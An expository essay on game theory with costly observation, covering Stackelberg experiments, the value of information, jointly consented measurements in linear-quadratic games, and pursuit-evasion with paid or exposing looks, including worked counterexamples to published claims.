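In *An experimental study of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (2004), Morgan and Várdy tested how a fee for observing the leader's move affects the leader's advantage. According to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, leaders kept their advantage when the fee was low and lost it when the fee was high.

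The equilibrium without looking is a poor guide to behaviour at low fees, since it predicts that any fee destroys the advantage. The mixed equilibrium does better because, like the advantage, it disappears when the fee is high enough. But a simpler explanation would produce the same pattern. Followers may look less often as the fee rises, as the harbour office does, until leaders find it safe to play C. The leaders' profits can't separate these explanations, but the looking rates could. In the mixed equilibrium, the rate stays level as the fee rises and then drops to zero, whereas under the simpler explanation it declines gradually.

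Laboratory tests of Bagwell's two-by-two game with noise gave a similar result. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report that followers tended to ignore low levels of noise and respond to what they saw, and that leaders took advantage by often choosing the leader's quantity. This behaviour is simpler than the mixed equilibrium requires, because a follower in that equilibrium sometimes disregards what it sees. In *Cournot or Stackelberg Competition*, a survey of the experiments, Hildenbrand (2010) describes the prediction that assumes free observation as nearly perfect for these small games.

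Results from larger games match the predictions less closely, even when looking is free. Hildenbrand describes an experiment by Huck and colleagues that used the same prices and costs as the bakeries that could bake any amount, with 134 students in seven sessions of ten rounds. When students were newly paired with strangers, leaders mostly produced less than the predicted 12, and followers typically produced more than the predicted 6.

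A follower who overproduces can hurt the leader badly. If the leader produces 12 and the follower answers with 10 instead of 6, the follower's profit falls from 36 to 20, but the leader's falls from 72 to 24. A leader who fears this response will produce less. So when a leader in a costly-observation experiment gains nothing from moving first, the fee may not be the only cause. A fair test has to compare the leader's profit with what leaders earn when looking is free, rather than with the theoretical 72.

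### When knowing more makes a player worse off

The follower in the two-batch game earns 4 if it cannot see the leader's batch and 2 if it can see the batch for free. A free observation could never hurt a single decision-maker, who could ignore it. The follower can ignore it too, but the leader has already baked a large batch, expecting the follower to look.

Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objected to the usual way of describing such cases. The games with and without free observation differ both in what the follower knows and in what the leader knows about the follower. To isolate the effect of the follower's own information, Neyman placed both games inside one larger game and showed that a player who alone becomes better informed cannot be worse off in equilibrium.

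Suppose that in the two-batch game the leader knows only the probability that the follower can see the leader's ovens. If that probability is below one half, the leader plays C and the follower earns 4. If it is above one half, the leader plays S and the follower earns 2. In either case, the follower earns the same amount whether or not it can see the ovens, so its loss of 2 comes from the leader's belief that it probably can.

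Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer analyse a similar game in which the follower's profit drops from 6 to 2 once the leader is confident enough that the follower can see its move. When the leader puts that probability between two thirds and three quarters, it randomises, and a follower who sees the move earns 3.33 on average, compared with 2.67 for one who doesn't. In that range, the information therefore benefits the follower, provided that the leader's belief stays the same.

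If the leader could check in advance whether the follower would see its batch, the follower would therefore pay up to 2 to have its view blocked, and the leader would pay up to 1 to keep it open. An outsider who controlled the view could earn money from either of them, and would earn more from blocking it. Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990), in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, studied such outsiders, whom they called mavens, who know something relevant to a game but don't play in it. They asked which outcomes a maven could bring about as the game's only equilibrium by passing on information, and derived a formula for what the maven's information is worth.

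Zero-sum games are an exception. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer note that in these games, extra information never reduces the equilibrium payoff of the player who receives it, even if the opponent knows the player has it. A player's equilibrium payoff is the most that player can guarantee against any opponent, and a player with more information can guarantee at least as much as before. A free radar sweep therefore could not harm the pursuer in the opening chase if only the pursuer received the data.

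Information that everybody receives can also cause harm by destroying opportunities to trade. Suppose two farmers know that rain will fall on one of their fields, with equal chances, and that the lucky one will harvest 100 sacks and the other none. If they agree in advance to share, each is sure of 50. But if, before they agree, a forecaster announces which field will get the rain, the lucky farmer has no reason to share. If each farmer's satisfaction is the square root of the number of sacks he gets, sharing gives each 7.1, while the announcement leaves them with an average of 5. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, concluded that a community of identical people should pay an expert nothing to tell them all which future state will occur if they can use the news only to trade with each other.

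For firms that compete in quantities, Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (2003) identified some kinds of industry in which public information has positive value and others in which it has negative value. *Positive Value of Information in Games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2002) described a class of games in which more information benefits everyone. When the players in these games are fully informed, only one combination of payoffs is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other combination makes one player better off without making another worse off. Two lifeboat crews searching for the same swimmer are an example, since neither crew gains from the other's ignorance.

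Price competition lies between these cases. In an experiment that Hildenbrand describes, two firms have no costs, and each sells 16 − 2p + r units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. If both firms choose at once, each charges 5.33 and earns 56.9. If the follower sees the leader's price for free, the leader charges 5.71, because it knows that the follower will respond with a higher price, and the follower charges 5.43. The leader then earns 57.1 and the follower 58.9, so both earn more than when they choose at once, and the follower gains more than the leader.

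A fee for a secret look removes this gain for both firms. The leader's best price is again predictable, so the follower doesn't pay to see it, and they end up back at 5.33. But if the follower could buy its look openly, before the leader set a price, it would gain by paying any fee up to about 2. This firm wants its rival to know that it is looking, unlike the bakery that follows, which wants its rival to know that it isn't.

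## What happens when both players must agree to pay for a measurement?

In the last section, the follower bakery pays for its measurement in secret and keeps the result to itself. Maity and colleagues studied the opposite arrangement, in which a measurement takes place only if both players ask for it. Both then pay, and both see the result.

Suppose two tugs from rival companies are holding a barge near its berth in a shifting wind. Let x be the barge's distance from the berth, u1 and u2 the pulls of the two tugs, and w the shove from the wind:

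x(t+1) = x(t) + u1(t) + u2(t) + w(t)

Both captains want x to stay near zero, but each would rather the other burned the fuel. In each period, player i pays qᵢx² for the barge's position and uᵢ² for its own pull, and there is a final charge of qᵢx² after the last move. (The general model has many dimensions, and can also charge each player for the other's effort.)

The captains can observe the barge's exact position, x, through a link with two switches, one for each captain. If both close their switches, both see x, and player 1 pays a fee L1 while player 2 pays L2. If only one does, neither sees x and neither pays. In each period, the captains set their switches simultaneously, see either the position or nothing, and then pull.

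Maity and Baras's earlier paper, *Optimal Strategies for Stochastic Linear Quadratic Differential Games with Costly Information*, studies a zero-sum game in which the two players choose the measurement times together. The 2017 paper makes each player's consent a move in the game, so a measurement happens only if it suits both players.

The captains also see each other's past pulls and requests, so they always have the same information and neither has to guess what the other believes. Each period can start a new subgame that is fully described by the shared estimate and its error variance, which makes the game unusually easy to solve. As late as 2025, Aggarwal and colleagues called the joint design of equilibrium steering and looking a largely open problem.

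### Solve the steering, then the looking

The first step is to find the steering rules, which, as in the one-captain problem, do not depend on the timetable of looks. There are now two weights, K1(t) and K2(t), because the same known gap can cost the players different amounts. For the tugs,

Kᵢ(t) = qᵢ + Kᵢ(t+1) × (1 + Kᵢ(t+1)) / (1 + K1(t+1) + K2(t+1))²

and player i closes a share Kᵢ(t+1) / (1 + K1(t+1) + K2(t+1)) of the estimated gap. If both state weights are 1, both K's are 1 after the last move. Before that move each tug therefore closes a third of the gap and leaves the last third open, and each K is 1 + 2/9, or 1.22.

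These are the rules for feedback play, and they apply even if nobody takes a measurement. So the two towns in the first section could not escape the harm of feedback play by refusing to measure their lake, because in this game each town would still see how much the other removed and could respond to that.

The second step is to decide when to look. Let m be the *predicted variance*, the error variance that the players will have in this period if they do not look. Without a look, the error costs player i an expected qᵢm now, and the predicted variance in the next period is m plus the noise. With a look, the error becomes a known gap, which costs Kᵢ(t)m from then on, and the predicted variance in the next period is the noise alone. Player i gains from the look if

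Lᵢ < (saving from lower error variance later) − (Kᵢ(t) − qᵢ) × m

The last term is there because once the captains measure how far the barge has drifted, they burn fuel to bring it back, and some of the gap remains in the next period.

Maity and colleagues start at the last decision and work backwards. At each decision, the players take a measurement if and only if it would strictly lower both players' costs, assuming they follow the same rule from then on.

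This takes little computation, because an exact look removes all earlier error. The predicted variance then depends only on how long ago the last look was, so at time t it can take at most t + 1 values. For a game with T decision times, the players have to store at most T(T + 3) numbers between them. With T = 15, that is 270 numbers, compared with 32,768 possible timetables. The players can compute all of these numbers before the game starts.

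Maity and colleagues tried the procedure on a game with 15 decision times and fees of 1 and 1.5. The state had two coordinates. One player cared mostly about the first and the other mostly about the second, so they had some reason to disagree. Left alone, an estimation error in this system swings back and forth between the coordinates and grows by about 2% per period. The players looked five times, and each player's cost, fees included, was less than half of what it would have been with no looks at all. (These costs leave out the effect of the starting position, which the players knew and which no look could change.)

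That is a large saving for five measurements, but never measuring is an easy benchmark to beat when errors accumulate over 15 periods. The comparison doesn't show how much the players lost by having to agree.

### One decision, worked by hand

A game with a single decision shows how much the players lose by needing to agree. The numbers here and in the later examples were calculated from the paper's formulas and do not appear in the paper. Both state weights are 1, and the fees are 1 for player 1 and 1.5 for player 2, as in the simulation. The captains decide whether to look, then pull once, then pay the final charge.

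Suppose the barge is off its estimated position by some unknown distance. If the captains don't look, the whole error remains after the move, and each captain's penalty is the square of that error. If they look, each corrects a third of the error, leaving a third. Each captain's penalty is then 1/9 of the square for fuel plus 1/9 for the remaining error. Looking therefore reduces each captain's expected penalty by 1 − 2/9 = 7/9 of the predicted variance m, before the fee.

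A shared look is worth more to a captain than a look taken while steering alone, because the other captain also acts on it. A captain steering alone would correct half of the error. The fuel and the remaining error would each add a quarter of the squared error to the captain's loss, so the look would save only m/2.

A measurement saves each player 7m/9. Player 1 pays 1 for it, so Player 1 wants to measure if m is above 1.29. Player 2 pays 1.5, so Player 2 wants to measure if m is above 1.93. Together they save 14m/9 and pay 2.5, so measuring lowers their joint cost if m is above 1.61.

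| Predicted variance m | Player 1's gain from a look | Player 2's gain | Joint gain | Do they look? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.22 | −0.72 | −0.94 | No |
| 1.5 | 0.17 | −0.33 | −0.17 | No |
| 1.8 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.30 | No |
| 2.1 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.77 | Yes |

Between 1.61 and 1.93, player 2 vetoes a measurement that would raise the players' combined payoff. At 1.8, for example, player 1 would gain 0.40 from the measurement, but player 2 would lose 0.10. The combined loss from the veto is largest just below 1.93, at 0.5.

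Maity and colleagues describe the general problem that players may reject measurements that would lower their joint cost. Every measurement they do agree to lowers the joint cost, because it lowers each player's cost. The veto does protect each player, because under the paper's rule neither ends up worse off than if the link did not exist.

If the players could pay each other, the problem would go away. At m = 1.8, player 1 could offer player 2 between 0.10 and 0.40 to close the switch. They could also split the total fee of 2.5 equally. Each would then want to look when m is above 1.61, which is exactly when looking benefits them jointly. Equal shares work here because looking is worth the same to both. If it were worth twice as much to one player, that player would have to pay two thirds of the fee. The paper's model has no such payments, and each player's fee is fixed.

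A manager in charge of both tugs would also change the steering. Each captain ignores what the other saves when the barge comes closer to its berth, so both pull too little. The manager would have each tug close 40% of the gap instead of 33%. A look would then save 1.6m in total, and the manager would buy it whenever m was above 1.56. Maity and colleagues compare the players with such a manager in a special case where the players are alike and each also pays for the other's effort. The steering is then the same with or without a manager, and only different fees can lead to different decisions about when to look. Maity and colleagues define the extra cost of leaving the decision to the players as the *price of anarchy*, but they leave its size for later work.

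The veto has a similar effect in a game that never ends. Suppose two harbour offices track the same drifting buoy, with the same error costs as in the second section, and both must pay to get a satellite fix. The first office's fee is 8 and the second's is 18. By the square-root rule, the first would like a fix every 4 periods and the second every 6. The second can refuse until the sixth period, so if the first agrees whenever it can, they get a fix every 6 periods, although a fix every 5 would minimize their joint cost.

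### Why never looking is always an equilibrium

Suppose each captain expects the other to leave their switch open for the rest of the game. Closing one switch alone has no effect, so neither captain gains by doing it. Never looking is therefore a Nash equilibrium. The same argument applies whatever has happened earlier in the game, so the equilibrium is also subgame-perfect. This holds at any fee and however lost the barge is.

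In the bakery game, the follower did not pay because it could already predict what it would see. The captains can end up without a look even when the information is worth far more to both of them than its price, because neither can gain by asking for it alone. In the one-decision game with m = 10, for example, a look would save each captain 7.78.

This is a coordination problem, like that of two ships that could both steer to port or both to starboard, except that here one equilibrium is better for both players. One might hope that a player would request the measurement just in case, since they pay nothing if the other player doesn't request it too. This is a good argument for making a request whenever the measurement would be worth the fee.

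The argument for asking just in case the other player agrees depends on requests being free. Maity and colleagues suggest a tiny charge for each request, to get rid of equilibria in which one player keeps asking in vain. With that charge, a player who expects a refusal strictly prefers not to ask, so the equilibrium with no measurements becomes more stable. In practice, a request may well use a little power or attention even if it is refused.

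### Is one equilibrium best for both players?

Maity and colleagues recognise that their game has many equilibria, but claim that one of them gives both players their lowest equilibrium cost and that their backward procedure finds it. Maity (2018) repeats the claim in *Controller Synthesis Under Information and Finite-Time Logical Constraints*. If it were true, the choice of equilibrium would hardly matter, since both players would want the same one.

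The claim is true with a single decision but can fail with two. With a single decision, if both players gain from a measurement, both prefer the equilibrium that includes it. If at least one player does not gain, no measurement can happen.

Suppose the captains can look twice, once before each of two moves. Player 1's state weight is 1 and player 2's is 2, perhaps because player 2's company owns the cargo. Both fees are 1 and the wind has variance 1. The captains initially estimate the barge's position as 0, with an error variance of 0.85.

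The first step is to work out how each player steers. After the last move, K1 = 1 and K2 = 2. At the second decision time, K1 = 1.125 and K2 = 2.375, and at the first, K1 = 1.118 and K2 = 2.396. Player 1 closes a quarter of the estimated gap on each move, and player 2 closes 53% on the first move and 50% on the second.

If the captains look only at the first time, the variance of 0.85 becomes a known gap, which adds 1.118 × 0.85 = 0.950 to player 1's cost. Player 1 also pays the fee of 1, and the error variances then add 1 and 2 while the wind goes unobserved, for a total of 4.950. For player 2 the same sum is 2.396 × 0.85 + 1 + 2 + 4 = 9.036.

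If the players measure only at the second time, the first error costs player 1 0.85. The predicted variance has then grown to 1.85, so the measurement costs 1.125 × 1.85 + 1 = 3.081, and the last disturbance adds 1, for a total of 4.931. Player 2's total is 1.7 + 5.394 + 2 = 9.094.

| When they look | Player 1's cost | Player 2's cost | Joint cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 5.550 | 11.100 | 16.650 |
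| First time only | 4.950 | 9.036 | 13.987 |
| Second time only | 4.931 | 9.094 | 14.025 |
| Both times | 5.075 | 8.411 | 13.487 |

If the players make only one measurement, player 1 wants it late and player 2 wants it early. Player 2 does more of the steering, so the steering effort that follows a measurement offsets more of what player 2 saves. An early measurement reduces the gap for two periods and a late one for only one period, but both require nearly the same effort per unit of error. Getting a longer reduction from that effort therefore matters more to player 2.

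The paper's rule works backward from the second decision. If the captains looked the first time, the predicted variance is 1. Another look would be worth 0.875 to player 1, less than the fee, so player 1 refuses. If they did not look the first time, the predicted variance is 1.85 and a look is worth 1.62 to player 1 and 3.01 to player 2, so they look. At the first decision, player 1 therefore expects a cost of 4.931 after refusing and 4.950 after agreeing, so player 1 refuses and the captains look only at the second time.

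Another pair of strategies is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and it gives player 2 a lower cost than the equilibrium that the paper's rule selects. Both players close their switches at the first time and leave them open at the second, whatever happened before. At the second time, neither can gain by deviating, because the other's switch is open. Refusing at the first time therefore means that no measurement is ever made. Player 1 agrees because its cost is 4.950 with the measurement and 5.550 without it, and player 2 agrees because its cost is 9.036 with the measurement and 11.100 without it.

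Player 1 prefers the late measurement and player 2 prefers the early one. Player 2 would do even better with both measurements, but no equilibrium includes both because player 1 would veto the second. So no equilibrium in this game is best for both players.

The paper's argument makes an error when it works backward from one decision to the previous one. It assumes that after a refusal, the players will play the equilibrium that is best for them from that point, but they might not. If they expect a bad outcome after a refusal, they may agree to a measurement that they would otherwise have turned down. The backward procedure misses this equilibrium because it stores only one future for each predicted variance, although the paper presents it as a way to find all equilibria.

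Restricting the players to simple strategies does not help either. Maity and colleagues emphasise equilibria in which the decision to look depends only on the time and the error variance. The strategies in the early-look equilibrium are even simpler, since each captain needs to know only whether the decision is the first or the second.

Subgame perfection does not rule out the threat behind this equilibrium, although it did rule out the evader's threat to ram the pursuer. Each captain is willing to refuse the second look because the other will refuse it too.

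Still, there is good reason to doubt that real captains would behave like this. After a refusal at the first time, a look at the second would save 0.62 for player 1 and 2.01 for player 2, after fees. Two captains with a radio could easily agree to it, and if player 1 expects that, the threat won't influence player 1. If players always take a look when both would gain from it, the paper's rule correctly describes what they will do. The rule remains a sensible way to choose an equilibrium, even though player 2 might have preferred another.

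The disagreement is also small. Player 2 loses 0.057 by looking late instead of early, and player 1 gains 0.019, each less than 1% of that player's cost. With these weights and fees, they disagree about the better time for a single look only if the starting variance is between about 0.82 and 0.87. This counterexample refutes the general claim, but it gives no reason to think the paper's rule usually picks a bad equilibrium.

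In this example, the players' joint cost is lowest, at 13.487, when they look both times. Player 1's veto raises it by 0.54, or about 4%, under the paper's rule. If the players fail to coordinate and end up in a worse equilibrium in which they never look, it rises by 3.16, or 23%, about six times as much as under the veto. Player 2 could again easily compensate player 1 for giving up the veto, because looking twice instead of only once, late, would lower player 2's cost by 0.68 and raise player 1's by 0.14.

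### Using consent as a bargaining tool

A captain who can refuse a look may also be able to influence how the other steers. Suppose the captains skip the first look, and player 2 will agree to the second only if player 1 pulls harder than usual on the first move. If player 1 doesn't, both refuse the second look, and this mutual refusal is an equilibrium from then on. Player 1 would be worse off by 0.62 without that look. Pulling harder than its own best response by an amount d makes player 1 worse off by 2.125d², so it would accept an extra pull of up to 0.54, which is more than its usual pull of 0.5 when the estimated gap is 2.

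This kind of bargain could help both players, because each normally pulls too little. But it contradicts the first step of the paper's solution, which says that the steering rules are the same for any looking strategies. The proof assumes that past steering cannot affect the decisions to look. This is true if the captains look according to only the time and the error variance, as under the paper's rule. But in this game they see each other's past pulls, and if they can also respond to those when deciding whether to look, the assumption may fail.

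### When looks are rationed instead of priced

In another 2017 paper, *Asymptotic Policies for Stochastic Differential Linear Quadratic Games with Intermittent State Feedback*, Maity and Baras use the same kind of switch in a game without a deadline. The players must still close the switch together, but they face a limit on the number of measurements instead of a fee. Maity and Baras do not claim that one measurement schedule will suit both players in every case.

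In one version of the game, future costs count for less than present ones and the players share a fixed number of measurements, which they may want to use at different times. Maity and Baras treat this as a two-objective problem and look for the *Pareto frontier*, the set of timetables for which neither player's cost can fall unless the other's rises. Each point on the frontier comes from minimising a weighted average of the two costs. A weight near 1 for player 1 gives a timetable close to the one player 1 prefers. The method doesn't determine which weight to use, so the players would have to settle it by bargaining or some other means.

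In the other version, the players care about their average cost over unlimited time, and the number of measurements per unit of time is limited. Here they agree to use the full allowance and space the measurements evenly, even if they put very different weights on the state. The reason is the same as for the harbour office with a budget, and it applies to each player, whatever the size of their costs.

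The tugs' disagreement about timing therefore depends on their deadline. With only two moves left, an early look and a late one lead to different amounts of work and help for different lengths of time, and the players can weigh these differences differently. In a long game with average costs, one interval is much like another. When looks carry a fee, the players can still disagree about how often to look, as the two harbour offices do. If looks are limited in number instead, that disagreement disappears too, because nobody has a reason to turn down a free look.

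All of this depends on the two players seeing the same thing when the link opens. *Stochastic Differential Linear-Quadratic Games with Intermittent Asymmetric Observations*, by Maity, Raghavan and Baras, covers a variant in which both players must still agree to pay, but each then receives a private observation.

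## What if looking also reveals the observer?

The tug captains share their measurements because they share a link. A pursuer may have to share its measurements because the radar pulse that finds the evader also reveals the pursuer's position. Similarly, active sonar can find quiet objects that passive sonar misses, but it may expose the submarine that uses it. In these cases, a look costs the fee plus whatever the opponent gains from the information.

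Huang and Zhu built this second drawback into the pursuit game from the first section. Either player can look at any time without the other's consent. Whoever looks pays the fee, and both players then see the exact state.

### The game

The state x is the position, and sometimes also the velocity, of the pursuer relative to the evader. It follows

dx = Ax dt + B_p u_p dt − B_e u_e dt + C dw

where A describes how the state changes on its own, u_p and u_e are the players' controls, B_p and B_e turn those controls into movement, and w is random motion. The pursuer tries to minimize, and the evader to maximize, the expected value of

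J = O_p N_p − O_e N_e + x(T)′Q_T x(T) + ∫ (x′Qx + u_p′R_p u_p − u_e′R_e u_e) dt

Here O_p and O_e are the fees per look, and N_p and N_e are the numbers of looks. The remaining terms are the usual quadratic cost of distance and effort, up to a deadline T. Each player's fee counts as a gain for the other, which keeps the game zero-sum.

A chase along a line, with no drift, is enough to show how the game works. (The figures for it come from Huang and Zhu's formulas but do not appear in their paper.) Let the pursuer close the gap at speed p and the evader open it at speed e:

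dx = (e − p) dt + c dw

The pursuer's cost per unit of time is qx² + p² − re², where r is the weight on the evader's effort relative to a weight of 1 on the pursuer's. If r is above 1, the pursuer is more *manoeuvrable* than the evader because it can move more for the same cost.

As in the first section's chase, both players base their moves on a shared estimate of the gap between them, and each look resets that estimate to the true gap. In a long chase, the pursuer closes the gap at a rate of K times the estimate, while the evader widens it at a rate of K/r times the estimate, where K = √(q / (1 − 1/r)).

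### What an error costs

Suppose r = 10 and q = 1, so K is 1.054. An error in the estimate makes the pursuer's speed wrong by K times that error, which adds 1.11 to its loss per unit of error variance. But the evader uses the same wrong estimate, and its mistakes reduce that loss by 0.11, so the pursuer's net loss is 1 per unit of error variance.

In general, the error weight is K²(1 − 1/r), or with several dimensions

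φ = K (B_p R_p⁻¹ B_p′ − B_e R_e⁻¹ B_e′) K

The bracket is the difference between the two players' manoeuvrability.

| Price of the evader's effort, r | Cost of the pursuer's mistakes | Gain from the evader's mistakes | Net error weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The net weight is always 1, for the same reason as with the ship over the wreck: an unseen shove only delays the correction.

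The table also shows how much exposure reduces the value of a look to the pursuer. *Strategies for Two-Player Differential Games with Costly Information*, by Maity and Baras, studies private looks. Each player guards against an opponent that might see everything, and so counts only its own mistakes. By that measure, a private look would be worth 1.11 per unit of variance against the least manoeuvrable evader in the table and 5 against the most manoeuvrable. A look that both players see is worth 1 against either, so exposure removes a tenth of the value in the first case and four fifths in the second.

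In *Optimal Intermittent Sensing for Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2023), the evader can see the pursuer all the time, so looking exposes nothing more about the pursuer. When the opponent has continuous sight, Aggarwal and colleagues also count only the mistakes of the player who has to look.

### Who looks, and how often

The evader never looks, even if looking is free. A look would improve both players' steering, but it would help the pursuer more. This is true whatever the pursuer's observation strategy is.

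Maity and Baras had already studied a zero-sum game in which the players choose measurements jointly. They found that the weaker player prefers never to look, so they proposed a compromise that kept both players' costs close to their ideal values. Huang and Zhu need no compromise because the pursuer can look without the evader's agreement. If the evader could veto observations, as a tug captain can, neither player would ever look.

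If the players are equally manoeuvrable, the error weight is zero and the pursuer doesn't pay to look either, since any improvement in its steering is cancelled by the evader's. The weight in the table stays at 1 as r approaches 1 because the table is for an endless chase, where even a small advantage has time to matter. With a deadline and no final charge, the error weight at r = 1.25 is 0.18 when one unit of time is left and 0.96 when five are left. The closer r is to 1, the more time must be left for the weight to get near 1.

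A more manoeuvrable pursuer looks constantly if looking is free, but only a finite number of times before the deadline if there is a fee, because infinitely many looks would cost more than never looking.

When the chase has no deadline and the players care about average cost, the error weight no longer changes with time, so the pursuer looks at regular intervals. If Σ(t) is the error variance at time t after a look, the best interval Δ satisfies

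Δ × φΣ(Δ) − ∫₀^Δ φΣ(t) dt = O_p

(with several dimensions, φΣ stands for the trace of the matrix product). This is the harbour office's test in continuous time, with the current cost of error set against the average cost so far. On the line, φ = q and Σ(t) = c²t, so the equation becomes qc²Δ²/2 = O_p, which gives

Δ = √(2O_p / qc²)

This is the square-root rule again. With q = c = 1 and a fee of 2, the pursuer looks every 2 units of time. r does not appear in the formula.

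Huang and Zhu also show that under this plan the expected value of x goes to zero and its variance stays bounded. Because x is a relative position, being ahead of the evader cancels out being behind it in the average. The actual distance keeps fluctuating, although they describe the result as the expected distance going to zero.

With a deadline, the error weight changes over time and the looks need not be evenly spaced. At the best times, moving a look slightly later would add as much weighted error before it as it would remove after it. Once the pursuer has chosen when to look first, this condition determines the time of each later look in turn. A computer therefore only has to search for the time of the first look. For a ten-second chase, halving the search range about 20 times locates it to within a hundred-thousandth of a second.

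### An upper bound that is easy to misread

Huang and Zhu prove that the best number of looks is at most

(1/O_p) × ∫₀^T φ(t)Σ(t) dt

The integral is the total cost of error if the pursuer never looks, and no sensible pursuer would spend more than this on fees. This gives a bound on the number of looks that is inversely proportional to the fee. The paper concludes that the best number of looks is also inversely proportional to the fee, but this doesn't follow from the bound and is false on the line.

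Suppose the chase lasts 20 units of time, with q = c = 1 and a final penalty of Kx², which keeps the error weight at 1 throughout.

| Fee | Best interval | Best number of looks | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.5 | 39 | 1,600 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 19 | 400 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 100 |

When the fee quadruples, the bound falls to a quarter, but the number of looks only about halves. In this case the bound is the square of the number of intervals. It is so high because it allows the pursuer to spend as much on fees as never looking would cost, although a few looks remove most of that cost.

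### A six-second chase

Huang and Zhu simulated a chase on a plane in which the players control their acceleration. They start about 104 units apart, and the penalty on the pursuer's effort is 80% of the penalty on the evader's. Noise with a variance of 16 per second disturbs each player's position and velocity. The chase ends after six seconds with a penalty of ten times the squared distance between the players.

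The last column below, calculated from the paper's equations, gives the root-mean-square error in the final relative position, assuming both players follow the paper's steering rules. The typical final distance cannot be smaller than this error.

| Fee per look | Looks | What happened in the run | Typical error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0 | The pursuer lost track of the evader and overshot | 71 |
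| 900 | 2, at 2.06 s and 3.87 s | The distance fell to about 5 | 18 |
| 10 | 25 | The distance fell to nearly zero before the end | About 4, if the looks are evenly spaced |

At a fee of 900, the first look showed that the evader was still in almost the same direction, so both players barely changed course. The second look showed that the direction had changed, and both turned sharply.

Cutting the fee to one-ninetieth raised the number of looks from 2 to 25. If the number were inversely proportional to the fee, it would have risen to 180.

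Huang and Zhu conclude that the pursuer can do fairly well with only two looks. Two looks help a great deal compared with none, but the final distance of 5 was lucky. The pursuer last looked 2.13 seconds before the end, and by then the error was large enough that the pursuer had at most a 7% chance of finishing that close.

Huang and Zhu doubled the noise variance in another run with two looks, and the pursuer failed to close the gap. They infer that noise helps a less manoeuvrable evader when looking is expensive, and that such an evader can escape if it makes itself costly to observe. They are right about the direction of the effect, since doubling the noise variance doubles the error variance between looks. With the same looking times, the typical error at the end would rise from 18 to 26. But there is only one run for each setting, and the description of this one is inconsistent. The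 text describes two looks, while the caption gives a fee of 10, at which the pursuer looked 25 times when there was less noise.

### When the pursuer waits too long

A more serious problem with Huang and Zhu's solution is that the evader may be able to gain by leaving the planned course. The tug captains could see each other's past pulls, so any deviation was obvious at once, but here the pursuer can't see an unexpected turn until its next look.

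In the chase with two looks, suppose the evader adds a constant acceleration a after the second look. By the end, the extra distance raises the pursuer's cost by about 54a², while the extra effort costs the evader only 4.3a². The evader therefore gains more the harder it accelerates. In the chase with no looks, the same manoeuvre adds about 3,600a² to the pursuer's cost and costs the evader 12a². So the steering rules are not an equilibrium in either chase.

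The paper's proof misses this because it shows only that some changes to the two strategies raise J and others lower it. In an equilibrium, the evader cannot raise J by changing only its own strategy.

Papers on related games include a condition that rules out such deviations. In *Sampled-data Nash equilibria in differential games with impulse controls*, by Sadana, Reddy and colleagues, players also commit to their moves between measurements. Each player's problem must be concave within every gap, which ensures that no large deviation benefits the player. *Defender-Attacker-Target Game* (2018) proves that an open-loop equilibrium exists if the evader's effort is penalized heavily enough for the length of the game. *Intermittent Redesign of Analog Controllers via the Youla Parameter* (2015), which treats the disturbance as an adversary, shows that the longest gap between samples determines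 the worst-case performance.

In the chase along a line with q = 1, the evader can gain by deviating if a gap is longer than

√r × (π/2 − arctan(K/√r))

The longest safe interval is 3.95 units of time when r = 10, 1.11 when r = 2 and 0.52 when r = 1.25. At r = 10, a fee of 2 makes the best interval 2, which is safe, but a fee of 8 would make it 4, which is slightly too long.

The pursuer's advantage had no effect on the best interval, but it does affect how long the pursuer can safely go without looking. If the evader is nearly as manoeuvrable, the pursuer has to look often even if the fee is high. A real evader can't accelerate without limit, so the pursuer's loss from a long gap would be finite. Still, an evader that knows the pursuer won't look for a while has good reason to change course.

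### A pursuer that can be shot

Huang and Zhu's model is also limited to games in which the players' interests are directly opposed and the pursuer is more manoeuvrable than the evader and plans all its looks in advance. Exposure helps the evader steer but puts the pursuer in no physical danger.

In October 2025, La Gatta, Mutzari and colleagues used reinforcement learning to relax these assumptions in *Strategic Communication under Threat*. In their game, a pursuer and an evader move at constant speeds on a map one kilometre square and control only their direction. The evader may be up to four times as fast as the pursuer. The pursuer wins if it comes within 25 metres of the evader, and the evader escapes if it survives for 1,000 seconds.

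Only the pursuer can look, by sending a query that shows both players the full state. The evader then shoots. If the players are d metres apart, the chance that the pursuer is eliminated is

2^(−d/s)

where s is the shooting radius, which varies from 25 to 100 metres. With s = 50, a query is fatal half the time at 50 metres, a quarter of the time at 100 and about 6% of the time at 200.

The pursuer gains 1,000 for a capture and loses 100 if shot, with smaller penalties for time, steering and hitting the edge of the map. The evader loses 1,000 if caught but gains nothing for shooting the pursuer, so the game is not zero-sum. A query has no penalty of its own, and its only downside is that it exposes the player who makes it.

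The researchers' program, SHADOW, learns separate rules for steering and querying. It also has a memory and a component that predicts the opponent's position and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. They trained it on 20,000 chases, then tested it and several alternatives on 500. One alternative queries on a fixed timetable, at regular intervals, and the last three programs in the table are other learning methods.

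| Pursuer | Wins | Shot | Runs out of time | Steps with a query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHADOW | 62.0% | 35.0% | 3.0% | 17.2% |
| Never queries | 18.4% | – | 81.6% | 0% |
| Queries every 5 steps | 18.2% | 81.8% | 0% | 20.4% |
| Every 20 steps | 48.0% | 52.0% | 0% | 5.6% |
| Every 40 steps | 57.6% | 41.6% | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| Every 50 steps | 27.6% | 27.4% | 45.0% | 2.6% |
| P-DQN | 39.6% | 4.2% | 56.4% | 4.6% |
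| MultiHead PPO | 27.2% | 5.6% | 67.2% | 6.6% |
| HyAR | 24.6% | 0.2% | 75.2% | 0.2% |

In Huang and Zhu's game, the pursuer should look all the time if looking is free. In the game discussed here, where looking also reveals the pursuer, looking every 5 steps is no better than never looking, because the pursuer nearly always gets shot. The other learning programs are rarely shot, but they usually run out of time.

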